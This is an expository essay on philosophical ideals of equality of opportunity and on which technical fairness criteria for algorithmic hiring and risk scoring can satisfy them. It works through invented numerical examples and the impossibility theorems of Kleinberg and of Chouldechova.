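# Formal and Substantive Equality of Opportunity in Algorithmic Decisions: Which Technical Fairness Criteria Can Achieve

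## Formal and substantive equality of opportunity, and how a decision algorithm works

Equality of opportunity is the ideal that people should compete on equal terms for desirable positions, such as jobs, university places and loans. Philosophers disagree about what equal terms are. Formal equality of opportunity requires that positions be open to all applicants and go to the best qualified at the moment of decision. Substantive equality of opportunity is a family of more demanding ideals, which also require that everyone have a fair chance to become qualified. The distinction now matters to computer scientists because employers, lenders and universities use algorithms to choose among applicants, and researchers have proposed various mathematical criteria for choosing fairly. Baumann and Rumberger (2018), in *State of the Art in Fair ML*, suggested that an algorithm with strong proxies for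 talent and ambition, and without any data from biased processes, could achieve substantive equality of opportunity.

### The warrior society

In *The Idea of Equality*, first published in 1962, Bernard Williams (2005) imagined a society in which great prestige attaches to a class of warriors, whose work takes physical strength. In the past, certain wealthy families supplied all the recruits. Reformers then change the rules so that anyone may compete for the places. The wealthy families still supply virtually all the warriors, because the rest of the population is too poorly fed to grow strong. When the reformers complain, the wealthy reply that they exclude people for being weak, not for being poor, and that it is just bad luck that the poor are also weak.

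Williams thought that most people would find this answer feeble, even cynical. Everyone knows that poverty leads to hunger and hunger to weakness, and the society could help prevent this by changing the distribution of wealth. He concluded that a system of allocation falls short of equality of opportunity when some sections of society do worse in it because of a disadvantage that further reform could remove. Every test excludes the people who fail it, so Williams needed the condition about reform to identify which exclusions count against equality of opportunity.

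Williams's real-life example was the "eleven-plus", the exam English grammar schools used to select pupils at age eleven. The higher a child's social class, the better they tended to do. Suppose Smith and Jones both take the exam, Smith having grown up in good conditions and Jones in bad but curable ones. The examiners apply the same criteria to both, but those conditions have already shaped the children they are judging. Williams counted curable conditions as part of what society does to the children, not as part of the children themselves.

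### What each ideal condemns

The wealthy families' contest does satisfy formal equality of opportunity. The term covers several views, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* orders by how many influences on success they rule out. The least strict rules out only legal bars and coercion. A slightly stricter version also requires the organisers to publicise the contest and forbids them to rig it with hurdles designed to keep certain people out, as American states once did with literacy tests for Black voters. Still stricter versions forbid nepotism and direct discrimination by race, sex or religion. The meritocratic version adds a positive requirement that the outcome depend on who is best qualified. In an earlier version of the same entry, Richard Arneson concluded that a lottery violates formal equality whenever the employer could feasibly have found out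 who would do the job better, even though it gives every applicant an identical chance.

Writers disagree about how thoroughly formal equality of opportunity requires an employer to assess each applicant. This matters for algorithms because they judge a person by what has been true of other people with similar records. Suppose absenteeism is somewhat more common in one group of young workers than in others, and an employer rejects every applicant from that group because checking each person would cost too much. This is usually called statistical discrimination. Arneson reasoned that it need not violate formal equality, since the ideal can hardly require firms to spare no expense. Baumann and Rumberger held that it does, because the employer uses an irrelevant characteristic in place of a relevant one that is expensive to observe. The answer depends largely on why one values an open contest.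 If the point is to give each qualified person a fair hearing, the shortcut is objectionable even when it saves money.

Substantive views begin earlier, with the chance to become qualified. Arneson's retelling of the warrior society adds remedies one at a time: food supplements for those with poor diets, scholarships to military academies, coaches for every village. At some point one might say that everybody has had a good enough chance. But wealthy parents can still hire fencing and jousting tutors, and some families own horses. Whoever keeps going until no such advantage is left arrives at what the political philosopher John Rawls called fair equality of opportunity, on which people with the same native talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever their social background. With *T* for talent, *M* for ambition (the willingness to develop and use one's talent)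 and *B* for background, the condition is

$$P(\text{success} \mid T=t, M=m, B=b) = P(\text{success} \mid T=t, M=m, B=b')$$

for every level of talent and ambition and every pair of backgrounds. Fair equality of opportunity keeps the meritocratic contest and adds this condition to it.

Readers of Rawls disagree about what counts as "background." Some of his wording mentions only social class. Arneson's version also includes ethnicity. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses extending the ideal to gender, because a girl who has never met a woman in a given career may not see it as open to someone like her.

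A more serious difficulty is that the two halves of the ideal can conflict. The meritocratic half calls for selection on developed ability, but this is objectionable under the fair-chance half when social class has produced that ability. Selecting on native talent instead would not reliably pick the better qualified candidate. In the same entry's example, a tall, well-coordinated, very athletic person who has never practised basketball may have enormous native talent for the game, but is hardly better qualified for the team than someone less gifted who plays it well. Ambition raises a similar problem, because class and family also affect how much effort people are willing to make. Anyone who wants to reward talent and ambition therefore has to decide whether to consider them as they were at the start or as circumstances have since shaped them.

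Luck-egalitarian equality of opportunity holds that, because nobody chooses their native talent, only people's own responsible choices may make a difference to how they fare. Williams had seen that the argument for equality of opportunity might extend to native talent. He imagined an operation that improves the brain, which only the wealthier classes can afford for their children, and asked whether poorer children would then lack equality of opportunity. He noted that if everything about a person could be changed, equality of opportunity and absolute equality would seem to coincide. Luck egalitarians usually apply their ideal to how well a whole life goes, so they can accept unequal chances at a particular job if people's overall prospects are equal.

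The warrior society example shows fairly clearly how the ideals differ. A law that bars the poor from competing violates all of them. An examiner who passes his own nephew violates all but the most minimal formal views. Childhood hunger and private sword lessons are compatible with formal equality, including its meritocratic form, but not with fair equality of opportunity. Only luck egalitarians object when a well-fed, well-taught candidate fails because of an inherited slight build. None of the ideals is violated when a candidate with every advantage fails because he chose not to train.

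Meritocratic equality is mostly a rule for the person who makes a selection, while fair and luck-egalitarian equality describe a whole society. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, applies this contrast to algorithms. The narrow view is that a decision-maker should treat people similarly if they are similar now. The broad view is that society should let people of similar ability and ambition achieve similar outcomes. The middle view is that a decision-maker should sometimes treat dissimilar people similarly, because their present differences come from past injustice or misfortune that ought not to count.

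### How a decision algorithm works

Suppose a company that hires sales staff wants an algorithm to choose among applicants. Another chapter of the same textbook, *Classification*, describes the general procedure. The company starts from records of past employees. The features, *X*, are what it knew about each of them at the time of application: education, years of experience, marks from the interview. The label, *Y*, is the outcome that it wants to predict, say 1 for those who met their sales target in the first year and 0 for those who missed it. A learning program searches the records for patterns that connect features to label, and from these it computes a score for each new applicant. The ideal score would be

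$$r(x) = P(Y=1 \mid X=x),$$

the share of people with features *x* who have the label 1. A score of 0.7 means that about 70 in every 100 people with such a record met their target. That is a fact about the hundred people, and nobody can read off from it which thirty will fail.

The company sets a threshold *t* and hires applicants whose scores are above it. A threshold of 1/2 produces the fewest errors. If hiring a bad applicant is much worse for the company than rejecting a good one, it should set a higher threshold. This approach assumes that the decision does not change the outcome, which is often false. For example, a university that predicts which students will drop out may then help them stay.

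The company chooses the label, and nothing in the method requires it to choose a good one. As *Relative notions of fairness* points out, an employer could just as well train an algorithm to find applicants who will accept a low salary. The algorithm would then treat applicants alike if they were equally sensitive to pay, which may not deserve to be called equality of opportunity.

### From innate potential to decision

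The records in the company's files result from a long process, and much of the argument about algorithmic fairness concerns that process. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguished three "spaces". The construct space holds the qualities a decision-maker would ideally use, such as knowledge of the job. The observed space holds what the decision-maker can record in their place, such as years of experience. The decision space holds the outcomes. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, found that the construct space combines innate potential with realised ability, and used a distinction from Rawls to separate them. This gives a chain of four stages: innate potential, realised ability, measured data and decision.

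Suppose Smith and Jones, now grown up, apply for the sales job, and we rate their potential and skill on an invented scale from 0 to 10. Both were born with a potential for selling of 8, and they are equally ambitious. Smith went to good schools, and a family friend arranged an internship. Jones went to a poor school and spent the holidays stacking shelves. By the time they apply, Smith's selling skill is 8 and Jones's is 6. Hertweck and colleagues call whatever causes such a gap between people with equal potential *life's bias*. They leave open whether it is always unjust, though they think it clearly is in some cases, such as when gender stereotypes hold people back.

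The company cannot see ability, so it relies on CVs, motivation letters and interviews. These show Smith's internship but not the knack for talking to customers that Jones picked up in the shop. In the data, Smith scores 8 and Jones scores 4. This second distortion, the gap between what people can do and what the data show, is *measurement bias*. A third can enter at the final step if the algorithm, or the manager who uses it, treats the groups differently beyond the differences in the data, which Friedler and colleagues call direct discrimination.

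Whether better data would help Jones depends on the hiring threshold. If the company hires everyone who scores 5 or above, Jones loses the job only because of measurement bias, since an accurate test would have shown a 6. This violates even formal equality, because a qualified applicant is rejected. If the threshold is 7, Jones would be rejected even with a perfect test. That rejection is consistent with formal equality because Jones lacks the ability the job requires, but two people of equal talent and ambition have still had unequal prospects because of where they started.

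The label is also a record, so the same two biases can get into it. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes a city that predicts crime from arrest records. A label of 0 means only that the police have not caught a person breaking the law, and police catch more people in the neighbourhoods where they patrol more. An algorithm that predicts this label perfectly can therefore still be wrong about who commits crimes.

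Since nobody can observe the construct space, a designer has to assume something about it. Friedler and colleagues named two such assumptions, which they called worldviews. The first is "what you see is what you get": the data are a faithful picture of the qualities that matter. Formally, for any two people *p* and *q*, their distance in the construct space and their distance in the data differ by no more than a small amount,

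$$|d_{\text{construct}}(p,q) - d_{\text{observed}}(p,q)| \le \varepsilon.$$

The second, "we're all equal", holds that the relevant qualities are distributed in nearly the same way in every group, so any large difference between groups in the data must come from how the data were collected. A designer who accepts the first will read Jones's score of 4 as a measure of Jones's ability, while one who accepts the second will suspect the scoring if applicants from poor families score lower on average.

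Friedler and colleagues also allowed a looser reading of the second worldview: the groups may differ at the moment of decision, but for reasons outside people's control, such as the local school, so one should treat them *as if* they were equal. They saw no need to separate the two readings because the mathematics is the same. Hertweck and colleagues objected that the moral arguments differ. They distinguish "we're all equal" in potential from "we're all equal" in realised ability, and a person can hold both beliefs or neither. If applicants from rich and poor families are like Smith and Jones, they are equal in potential but not in realised ability, and correcting only the measurements will still leave a gap. Equal potential implies equal realised ability only where life's bias is absent.

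The choice of worldview also depends on what the selector is looking for. In Friedler and colleagues' example, a college may want students who have reached a high level by the time they apply, or students with high innate potential, however much of it they have developed. Following the economist John Roemer, they see such disagreements as being about the age up to which society should equalize opportunity and the age from which people should be held responsible for their own efforts.

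### The technical criteria

Most fairness criteria from computer science compare groups. In the table, *A* is the protected attribute, such as race or sex, and *a* and *b* are two of its values. *X* stands for the features, *Y* for the label (with 1 as the desirable outcome, such as doing well in the job), *R* for the score and *Ŷ* for the decision (with 1 for acceptance). *U* stands for unrecorded background factors.

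| Criterion | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the protected attribute | $\hat Y = f(X)$, with $A$ not among the features | The algorithm never receives the applicant's group. |
| Demographic parity | $P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=b)$ | Every group has the same acceptance rate. |
| Equal true positive rates | $P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=1, A=a) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=1, A=b)$ | Among people who would do well, every group has the same acceptance rate. |
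| Equalised odds | $P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=y, A=b)$ for $y=0$ and $y=1$ | The same holds among people who would do well and, separately, among people who would not. |
| Calibration | $P(Y=1 \mid R=r, A=a) = r$ for every score $r$ and group $a$ | A given score means the same chance of doing well in every group. |
| Predictive parity | $P(Y=1 \mid \hat Y=1, A=a) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat Y=1, A=b)$ | Among people accepted, the same share does well in every group. |
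| Counterfactual fairness | $P(\hat Y_b(U)=1 \mid x, a) = P(\hat Y_a(U)=1 \mid x, a)$ for a person with features $x$ in group $a$, where $\hat Y_b(U)$ is the decision had the group been $b$ | The decision would be the same had the person belonged to another group, with all that follows from it. |

Leaving out the protected attribute is the oldest approach to fairness and the easiest to defeat, because many features correlate slightly with group membership and together they can reveal it. *Classification* gives the example of browsing histories. A visit to one website is only weakly associated with being female, but a program can infer a person's sex with some confidence from a long list of visits. If the protected attribute helps to predict the label, a learning program will tend to reconstruct it from the remaining features.

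Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equal true positive rates and equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They called the first "equal opportunity", which is easily confused with the philosophical ideal. They wanted to fix two faults in demographic parity. First, a company could satisfy it by hiring qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another at the same rate. Second, when the label is more common in one group, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor (*Ŷ = Y* for everyone), which equalised odds always permits.

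Calibration and predictive parity compare outcomes across groups among people who received the same score or decision. Calibration often needs no special effort, because a program that predicts the label well will usually be right on average within each group it can detect. In the textbook's example, a standard model trained on census data to predict incomes in California, Texas and Florida produced scores that were close to calibrated for Black, white and Asian people, and for men and women, although it had not been designed to do so. Some definitions of predictive parity, including the one Kusner and colleagues use, also require equal outcome rates across groups among the people the algorithm rejects.

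An algorithm can satisfy one of these formulas and violate others. Suppose 100 people from well-off families and 100 from poor families apply to the sales company, and 50 of the well-off applicants and 20 of the poor applicants would do well. (The share of a group with the label of interest is its base rate, here 50% and 20%.) Among the well-off applicants, the algorithm accepts 40 of the 50 good candidates and 10 of the 50 others. Among the poor applicants, it accepts 16 of the 20 good candidates and 16 of the 80 others. Both groups have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, so equalised odds holds. But the company has hired 50 well-off applicants and 32 poor ones, which violates demographic parity. Also, 80% of the well-off hires will do well, compared with 50% of the poor hires, which violates predictive parity.

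*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) sorts the group criteria into three families, according to whether they equalise acceptance rates, error rates or the meaning of a decision, and notes that the three are incompatible except in trivial cases. Equalising acceptance rates or error rates usually requires a different threshold for each group. The conflict became famous through COMPAS, a tool that many American states and localities use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the news site ProPublica reported in 2016 that Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were much more likely to have received a high-risk score than white defendants who did not. Yet Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, so the scores had the same meaning for both groups even though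 the error rates differed.

Five of the seven criteria, from demographic parity to predictive parity, use only the statistics of group, label, and score or decision. Hardt and colleagues called such criteria "oblivious" and proved that two situations with different causes, and perhaps different verdicts on what is fair, can produce exactly the same statistics, so no oblivious test can tell them apart. For example, a gap between applicants from rich and poor families may look the same in these statistics whether bad schools or a badly designed interview produced it.

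Counterfactual fairness is meant to take causes into account. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of a certain race also like red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that leaves out race and charges by the colour of the car will overcharge them. In the simplest (linear) version of the example, an insurer that includes both race and colour in its prediction can separate the aggressive drivers from the people who merely like red, and its prices are counterfactually fair. To check the criterion for a particular person, one infers the unrecorded factors *U* from what is known about them, changes their group while holding *U* fixed, and works out what their features and the decision would then have been.

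Counterfactual fairness requires a causal model of how group membership affects everything else, and someone has to assume that model. The criterion can also rule out perfectly accurate predictions. In another of Kusner and colleagues' examples, a bank knows exactly which clients will default, some of them because a prejudiced employer refused them work. Lending on the basis of that knowledge would satisfy equalised odds but would not be counterfactually fair.

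## Mathematical results: when selection gives equal chances to equal talent and ambition

### The claim in symbols

In a survey of fairness methods, Baumann and Rumberger suggested that equalised odds and equal true positive rates can both satisfy formal equality of opportunity if nothing in the data collection is biased. They wrote that substantive equality "could in theory be achieved" with strong proxies for talent and ambition and no data from biased processes. They offered no proof, but the claim is precise enough to test.

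The half about formal equality is right as long as "can" means only that equalised odds is compatible with choosing the best qualified, not that it ensures this. An algorithm that perfectly predicts an unbiased label satisfies equalised odds and picks exactly the qualified people. But Hardt and colleagues point out that trivial algorithms satisfy it too, such as one that accepts everybody or one that ignores all information about the applicants.

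For the half about substantive equality, let *T* now stand for talent and ambition together, *A* for social background and *D* for the decision, with *D* = 1 for selection. Applied to a single decision, the condition for fair equality of opportunity becomes

$$P(D=1 \mid T=t, A=a) = P(D=1 \mid T=t)$$

for every level *t* and every background *a*. Liu, Shafi and colleagues (2021), in *RAWLSNET*, use the same condition, with getting a good job as the outcome. They add a clarification that is easy to miss. Two equally talented and ambitious people may well have different chances once we also take their training into account. The condition is about their chances before we do.

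### Why clean proxies are enough

Let *Z* be everything the algorithm uses about an applicant: one proxy or a long list of them. The proxies are clean if people with the same talent and ambition produce the same spread of values whatever their background:

$$P(Z=z \mid T=t, A=a) = P(Z=z \mid T=t).$$

The algorithm is a rule that turns *z* into a chance of selection, *q(z)*. For an ordinary threshold this is 0 or 1, and it can lie in between if the company breaks ties by lot. (With a limited number of places the threshold depends on who else applies, but in a large pool one applicant hardly moves it.) A person's chance of selection, given talent and background, is the average of *q(z)* over the values that such a person might produce:

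$$P(D=1 \mid T=t, A=a) = \sum_z q(z)\,P(Z=z \mid T=t, A=a) = \sum_z q(z)\,P(Z=z \mid T=t).$$

The right-hand side does not contain *a*, so the condition for fair equality holds. Hardt and colleagues use the same step when they note that if a score satisfies equalised odds, so does any decision derived from that score alone. The only difference here is that *T* replaces the recorded label. This change is mathematically trivial but matters a lot in practice, because the company has a record of the label but not of talent.

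The proxies have to be clean jointly, not just individually. Suppose that, among equally talented people, half of each group passes a written test and half passes an interview, so each result is clean on its own. Suppose also that in one group the same people pass both, while in the other those who pass the test are exactly those who fail the interview. A company that requires both passes will then accept half of the first group and nobody from the second.

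### What strength, labels and equal distribution contribute

The proof holds even if the proxies are weak. A lottery uses no information about anyone, so it gives everyone equal chances, including people of equal talent. Cleanness keeps background from affecting a person's chances, and strength determines how much talent improves them. In Baumann and Rumberger's formulation, then, the equality comes from leaving out the biased data, and the "strong proxies" make the selection useful.

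Strength does matter for equality when the proxy is nearly perfect. A perfect proxy is clean because it depends only on talent, and a nearly perfect one cannot be very unclean. If a yes-or-no proxy registers at least 95% of the talented people in every group, talented people's chances can differ between groups by at most five percentage points. A high overall rate does not guarantee this. Suppose that 95% of all talented people belong to a majority and 5% to a minority. A proxy that registers 99% of the talented people in the majority and 59% of those in the minority registers 97% of talented people overall, so it would look excellent in any test that pooled the two groups.

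The result holds even when the labels are biased, because the learning program uses them only to choose the rule *q*, and the proof holds for every *q*. Suppose supervisors at the sales company used to mark down staff from poor families. An algorithm that learns from their judgments but has only clean proxies as features cannot single out Jones, because Jones's features follow the same pattern as those of the equally talented and ambitious Smith.

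Biased labels can still spoil the ranking. If the supervisors disliked outspoken people, and good salespeople tend to be outspoken, the algorithm will learn to prefer the less talented from every background. And if some level of talent or ambition is more common among the poor, the algorithm may learn to mark down that level for rich and poor applicants alike. So, at least for equal chances, it is more important to leave data from biased processes out of the features than out of the labels. However, if a designer sets a different threshold for each group to equalise error rates measured against the biased labels, the decision depends directly on background and the proof no longer applies.

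Demographic parity needs a further assumption. The acceptance rate of a group is

$$P(D=1 \mid A=a) = \sum_t P(D=1 \mid T=t)\,P(T=t \mid A=a),$$

so clean proxies are certain to produce equal acceptance rates only if talent and ambition have the same distribution in every group. Liu and colleagues consider it extremely plausible, and perhaps morally obligatory, to assume this about talent. They do not say the same of ambition. If growing up poor makes people less willing to pursue a career, clean proxies for talent and present ambition will select fewer poor applicants, and the condition for fair equality will still hold.

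Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, showed how much demographic parity limits accuracy when the assumption is false. They compare decisions with the "construct", the quality that matters, and average the accuracy rates of two groups. If the shares of the two groups that have the quality differ by *d*, no rule that satisfies demographic parity can have an average accuracy above 1 − *d*/2. With shares of 60% and 40%, for example, the maximum is 90%.

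Even when the assumption is true, demographic parity does not guarantee fair equality. A company could accept the same share of each group but choose talented people from one and untalented people from the other. Hardt and colleagues made the same objection about qualified people.

### Two groups of a thousand

An invented example shows how much the criteria can differ. Two groups of 1,000 people apply for 750 places. Half of each group is talented, and everyone is equally ambitious. Group 1 grew up in good conditions, so 80% of its talented members and 20% of its other members have become qualified. In group 2, the figures are 40% and 10%. Group 1 therefore has 500 qualified people and group 2 has 250, which together equal the number of places.

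The table compares six ways of filling the places. The proxies in the table never register an untalented person, and they are equally likely to register a talented person whether or not that person is qualified. Any remaining places are filled by lottery from the people the proxy did not register. Each pair of figures lists group 1 first.

| Selection rule | Places | Chance if talented | Chance if not talented | Qualified among those selected |
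|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction of qualification | 500 / 250 | 80% / 40% | 20% / 10% | 100% |
| Demographic parity, qualified people first | 375 / 375 | 60% / 50% | 15% / 25% | 83% |
| Perfect proxy for talent | 375 / 375 | 75% / 75% | 0% / 0% | 60% |
| Proxy that registers 90% of the talented in group 1 and 60% in group 2 | 450 / 300 | 90% / 60% | 0% / 0% | 64% |
| Proxy that registers 60% of the talented in both groups | 375 / 375 | 64% / 64% | 11% / 11% | 54% |
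| Lottery | 375 / 375 | 37.5% / 37.5% | 37.5% / 37.5% | 37.5% |

Perfect prediction of qualification looks flawless by most of the technical criteria. In both groups the true positive rate is 100% and the false positive rate is 0%, so equalised odds holds. The scores (1 for the qualified, 0 for the rest) are perfectly calibrated. Yet a talented person from group 2 has half the chance of a talented person from group 1. This is bound to happen, because when the decision simply equals the label,

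$$P(D=1 \mid T, A) = P(Y=1 \mid T, A),$$

and any inequality in how people became qualified passes straight into the selection.

Under demographic parity, the company takes 375 people from each group. Group 1 has 500 qualified people for its 375 places, so each of them has a 75% chance, and a talented member of the group has a chance of 80% × 75% = 60%. In group 2, all 250 qualified people get in, including 200 who are talented. The company fills the other 125 places by lottery from the 750 unqualified people, 300 of whom are talented, which adds another 50 talented people. So 250 of the 500 talented people in group 2 get a place. The gap between talented people in the two groups shrinks from 40 percentage points to 10. The gap between untalented people reverses, so those in group 2 now have a better chance than those in group 1.

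A perfect proxy for talent closes both gaps, since 1,000 talented people compete for 750 places on equal terms. But the company selects 300 unqualified people and turns away 300 qualified ones, which violates the meritocratic form of formal equality. This may also be bad for third parties. If the places are for surgeons, for example, patients have reason to object. Roemer observes in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity* that theories of equal opportunity focus on fairness to competitors and pay little attention to what the winners can do for the rest of society. He thinks both are important.

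An auditor who compared the talent-based decisions with people's qualifications would also find them unfair. In group 1, 15% of unqualified people get a place, compared with 30% in group 2, which violates equalised odds. Of the people selected, 80% are qualified in group 1 and 40% in group 2, which violates predictive parity. The true positive rate is 60% in both groups, but only because the talented happen to make up four fifths of the qualified in each. The false positive rates differ because more of group 2's unqualified people are talented. To equalise them while still choosing only talented people, without regard to qualification, the company would have to accept all 500 talented people from group 1 and only 250 from group 2. Talented people's chances would then be 100% in group 1 and 50% in group 2, a larger gap than the one left by perfect prediction of qualification.

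The two imperfect proxies show the difference between strength and cleanness. The stronger one registers 90% of the talented in group 1 and 60% in group 2. All 750 people it selects are talented, but it restores a gap of 30 percentage points between the groups. The other proxy registers 60% in both groups. It misses more talented people and leaves 150 places to the lottery, but it gives the talented the same chance in both groups.

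If the company knew that the rates were 90% and 60%, it could correct the uneven proxy by picking a third of the registered people in group 1 at random and treating them as unregistered. This would turn the uneven proxy into the even one. Clean data are therefore sufficient but not strictly necessary for equal chances, because a designer who knows exactly how the data are biased, and who is allowed to use group membership, can undo the bias. However, nobody observes talent, so nobody can simply look up these rates.

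In this example, selection could satisfy both halves of Rawls's ideal at once if group 2 had grown up in the same conditions as group 1. Each group would then have 500 qualified people, and a lottery among those 1,000 would give the talented in both groups a 60% chance without admitting anyone unqualified. For this reason, Liu and colleagues intervene before hiring, for instance in college admissions, where a decision can still change who becomes qualified.

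### The impossibility theorems

Perfect prediction is rare, and without it the criteria that refer to the label can conflict. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a score can satisfy three requirements together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The score must be calibrated within each group, people with the positive label must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people with the negative label. The last two requirements adapt equalised odds to scores.

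The proof is short. Suppose a group has *N* members, of whom *μ* have the positive label. If the score is calibrated, the group's total score must equal *μ*. Now let *x* be the average score of people with the negative label and *y* the average score of people with the positive label. The total score is then also (*N* − *μ*)*x* + *μy*, so

$$(N-\mu)\,x + \mu\,y = \mu.$$

This equation has to hold for each group, with the same *x* and *y*. In the example above, where the label is qualification, group 1 has *N* = 1,000 and *μ* = 500, which gives *x* + *y* = 1. Group 2 has *μ* = 250, which gives 3*x* + *y* = 1. The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so every unqualified person has a score of 0 and every qualified person has a score of 1. If the base rates had been equal, the two equations would have been the same and many other pairs would have worked. For example, giving everybody a score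 equal to the base rate would meet all three fairness requirements, although such scores couldn't be used to choose among people.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly satisfy the three requirements only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The result holds however the scores are produced, so it applies to a panel of human judges as much as to an algorithm.

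Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found a similar conflict for yes-or-no decisions. Let *p* be a group's base rate, TPR and FPR its true and false positive rates, and PPV the share of accepted people who have the positive label. Out of every *N* people, the algorithm accepts *pN* × TPR who have the label and (1 − *p*)*N* × FPR who do not. The ratio of the latter to the former is (1 − PPV)/PPV, and rearranging gives

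$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot \text{TPR}.$$

If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV, their true and false positive rates cannot both be equal, unless there are no false positives or the algorithm accepts nobody who has the label. In the sales company example, only 20 of the 100 poor applicants would do well, and 50% of the poor hires did, compared with 80% of the well-off hires. If the company wants 80% of hires in both groups to do well, while still accepting 80% of the poor applicants who would do well, the formula gives a false positive rate of 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for poor applicants. The company could then accept only 4 of the 80 poor applicants who would not do well, while still accepting 10 of the 50 well-off applicants who would not.

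Chouldechova applied the formula to COMPAS, using records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. COMPAS satisfied predictive parity at the thresholds that mattered, so its error rates had to differ between the groups. To equalise the false positive rates while keeping predictive parity, the tool would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. Chouldechova thought it better, at least in some cases, to give up predictive parity, for instance by using a different threshold for each group.

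She also warned that the records show only who was caught, not everyone who reoffended. According to the FBI figures she cites, the police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If they catch offenders from one group more often, comparisons of error rates can mislead. The formula would still hold, as it does for any label, however biased.

The impossibility theorems are so general that they settle little about substantive equality. Kleinberg and colleagues make no assumption about how the labels were produced, and neither their equations nor Chouldechova's include talent. Perfect prediction escapes the conflict these theorems describe because it makes no errors to divide between the groups, but it can still leave a talented person from group 2 half as likely to be selected as a talented person from group 1.

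If talent replaces the label in the theorems and is equally common in both groups, the base rates are equal and the conflict disappears. For example, the proxy that registers 60% of the talented in both groups registers only talented people, and two sevenths of the people it does not register in each group are also talented. Scores of 1 for those it registers and 2/7 for the rest would therefore be calibrated with respect to talent. Acceptance rates and error rates with respect to talent are also equal across the groups. Someone who believes that talent is equally distributed, and who has clean proxies for it, faces no trade-off between these criteria until they also require the people selected to be qualified.

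Yeom and Tschantz reach a compatible result by asking when an algorithm produces a larger gap between groups than exists in the construct. They call this disparity amplification. If the labels are accurate, equalised odds rules it out. If the labels may differ from the construct, equalised odds can permit it, and perfect prediction of qualification is a case in point when the construct is talent: talent is equally common in the two groups, but their acceptance rates are 50% and 25%. Predictive parity is weaker still. As long as every label occurs in both groups, an algorithm can satisfy it while accepting nearly everyone from one group and nearly no one from the other. Which of these results applies depends on whether ability or potential is what matters, and mathematics cannot decide that. (Which ideal each criterion expresses is also a moral question, on which philosophers disagree.)

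### Ranking people within their own group

Roemer proposed a way to use scores that background has distorted. In *Equality of opportunity: A progress report* (2002), he divides the population into "types", groups of people with the same circumstances, such as their parents' social and economic status. He then measures how hard people have tried by their rank within their type. Suppose that effort is spread evenly between 1 and 2 in an advantaged type and between 0.25 and 1.25 in a disadvantaged one. A person at 1.25 is at the top of the disadvantaged type but would rank below three quarters of the advantaged type. Roemer concludes that the disadvantaged person has tried very hard and that an advantaged person at the same level has not, because the spread of effort within a type is a feature of the type, and nobody is responsible for the type they were born into.

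This method does not require observing effort directly. Roemer assumes that, once type and policy are fixed, differences in results come from effort, and that more effort leads to better results. A person at the 60th percentile of results within their type must then also be at the 60th percentile of effort within that type. Roemer and Trannoy (2013) note in *Equality of Opportunity* that other economists call this step from rank to effort the "Roemer Identification Assumption".

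The same reasoning works for talent and ambition, under two conditions. The first is that background may lower people's scores but must not change their order within the group. Formally, a person with talent *t* (here including ambition) and background *a* has the score *g*ₐ(*t*), where *g*ₐ can be a different function for each group but always increases with *t*. The other condition is that *T* has the same distribution in every group. Let *F(t)* be the share of people whose talent is *t* or lower. The rank of this person within their group is then

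$$P\big(g_a(T) \le g_a(t) \mid A=a\big) = P(T \le t \mid A=a) = F(t).$$

The distortion *g*ₐ has disappeared, so the rank depends only on talent and is a perfect proxy for it, even though it is computed from biased scores. If Smith's score of 8 and Jones's score of 4 each put them at the 90th percentile of their own group, they have the same talent, and a company that selects by rank will treat them alike. It will also accept the same share of each group, which satisfies demographic parity.

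Real scores also contain noise, but some of the reordering it causes does not make chances unequal. Suppose talent and chance produce an undistorted score in the same way in every group, and background then lowers that score by an amount that may depend on the group and the score but preserves the order within each group. Ranking people within their groups still removes the effect of background. Noise that affects all groups equally only makes the ranks a less accurate measure of talent. But noise that affects one group more than another, as when a test is less reliable for people who are not used to tests, can make chances unequal again.

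In the two-group example, selecting the top 375 people in each group by qualification amounts to the demographic parity rule, which gave the talented a 60% chance in group 1 and a 50% chance in group 2. The chances differed because the company knew only whether people were qualified, so it had to rank at random within the qualified and within the unqualified. Suppose instead that it has their full marks. In each group, the best quarter consists of 200 talented people and 50 others, and so does the next quarter, with the talented spread evenly through it. Group 2 has lower marks throughout because of its worse conditions, so only its best quarter reaches the pass mark, while the best half of group 1 does. These figures agree with the original example. If the company now takes the 375 people with the highest marks in each group, it selects 300 talented people from each, so the talented have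 a 60% chance in both groups. It also selects 625 qualified people, the same number as when it ranked at random.

The weak point is the assumption that talent and ambition have the same distribution in every group. Roemer does not need it, because he *defines* people at the same rank within their groups as having made the same degree of effort. But for anyone who wants to know whether two people have equal talent, it is a factual assumption, and it may be false of applicants even if it is true of the population. Suppose talent has the same distribution among rich and poor people, but the most talented 40% of the rich apply and only the most talented 10% of the poor do. The median rich applicant is then at the 80th percentile of talent, and the median poor applicant is at the 95th. Ranking applicants within groups would treat these two as equals, which would disadvantage the poor applicant.

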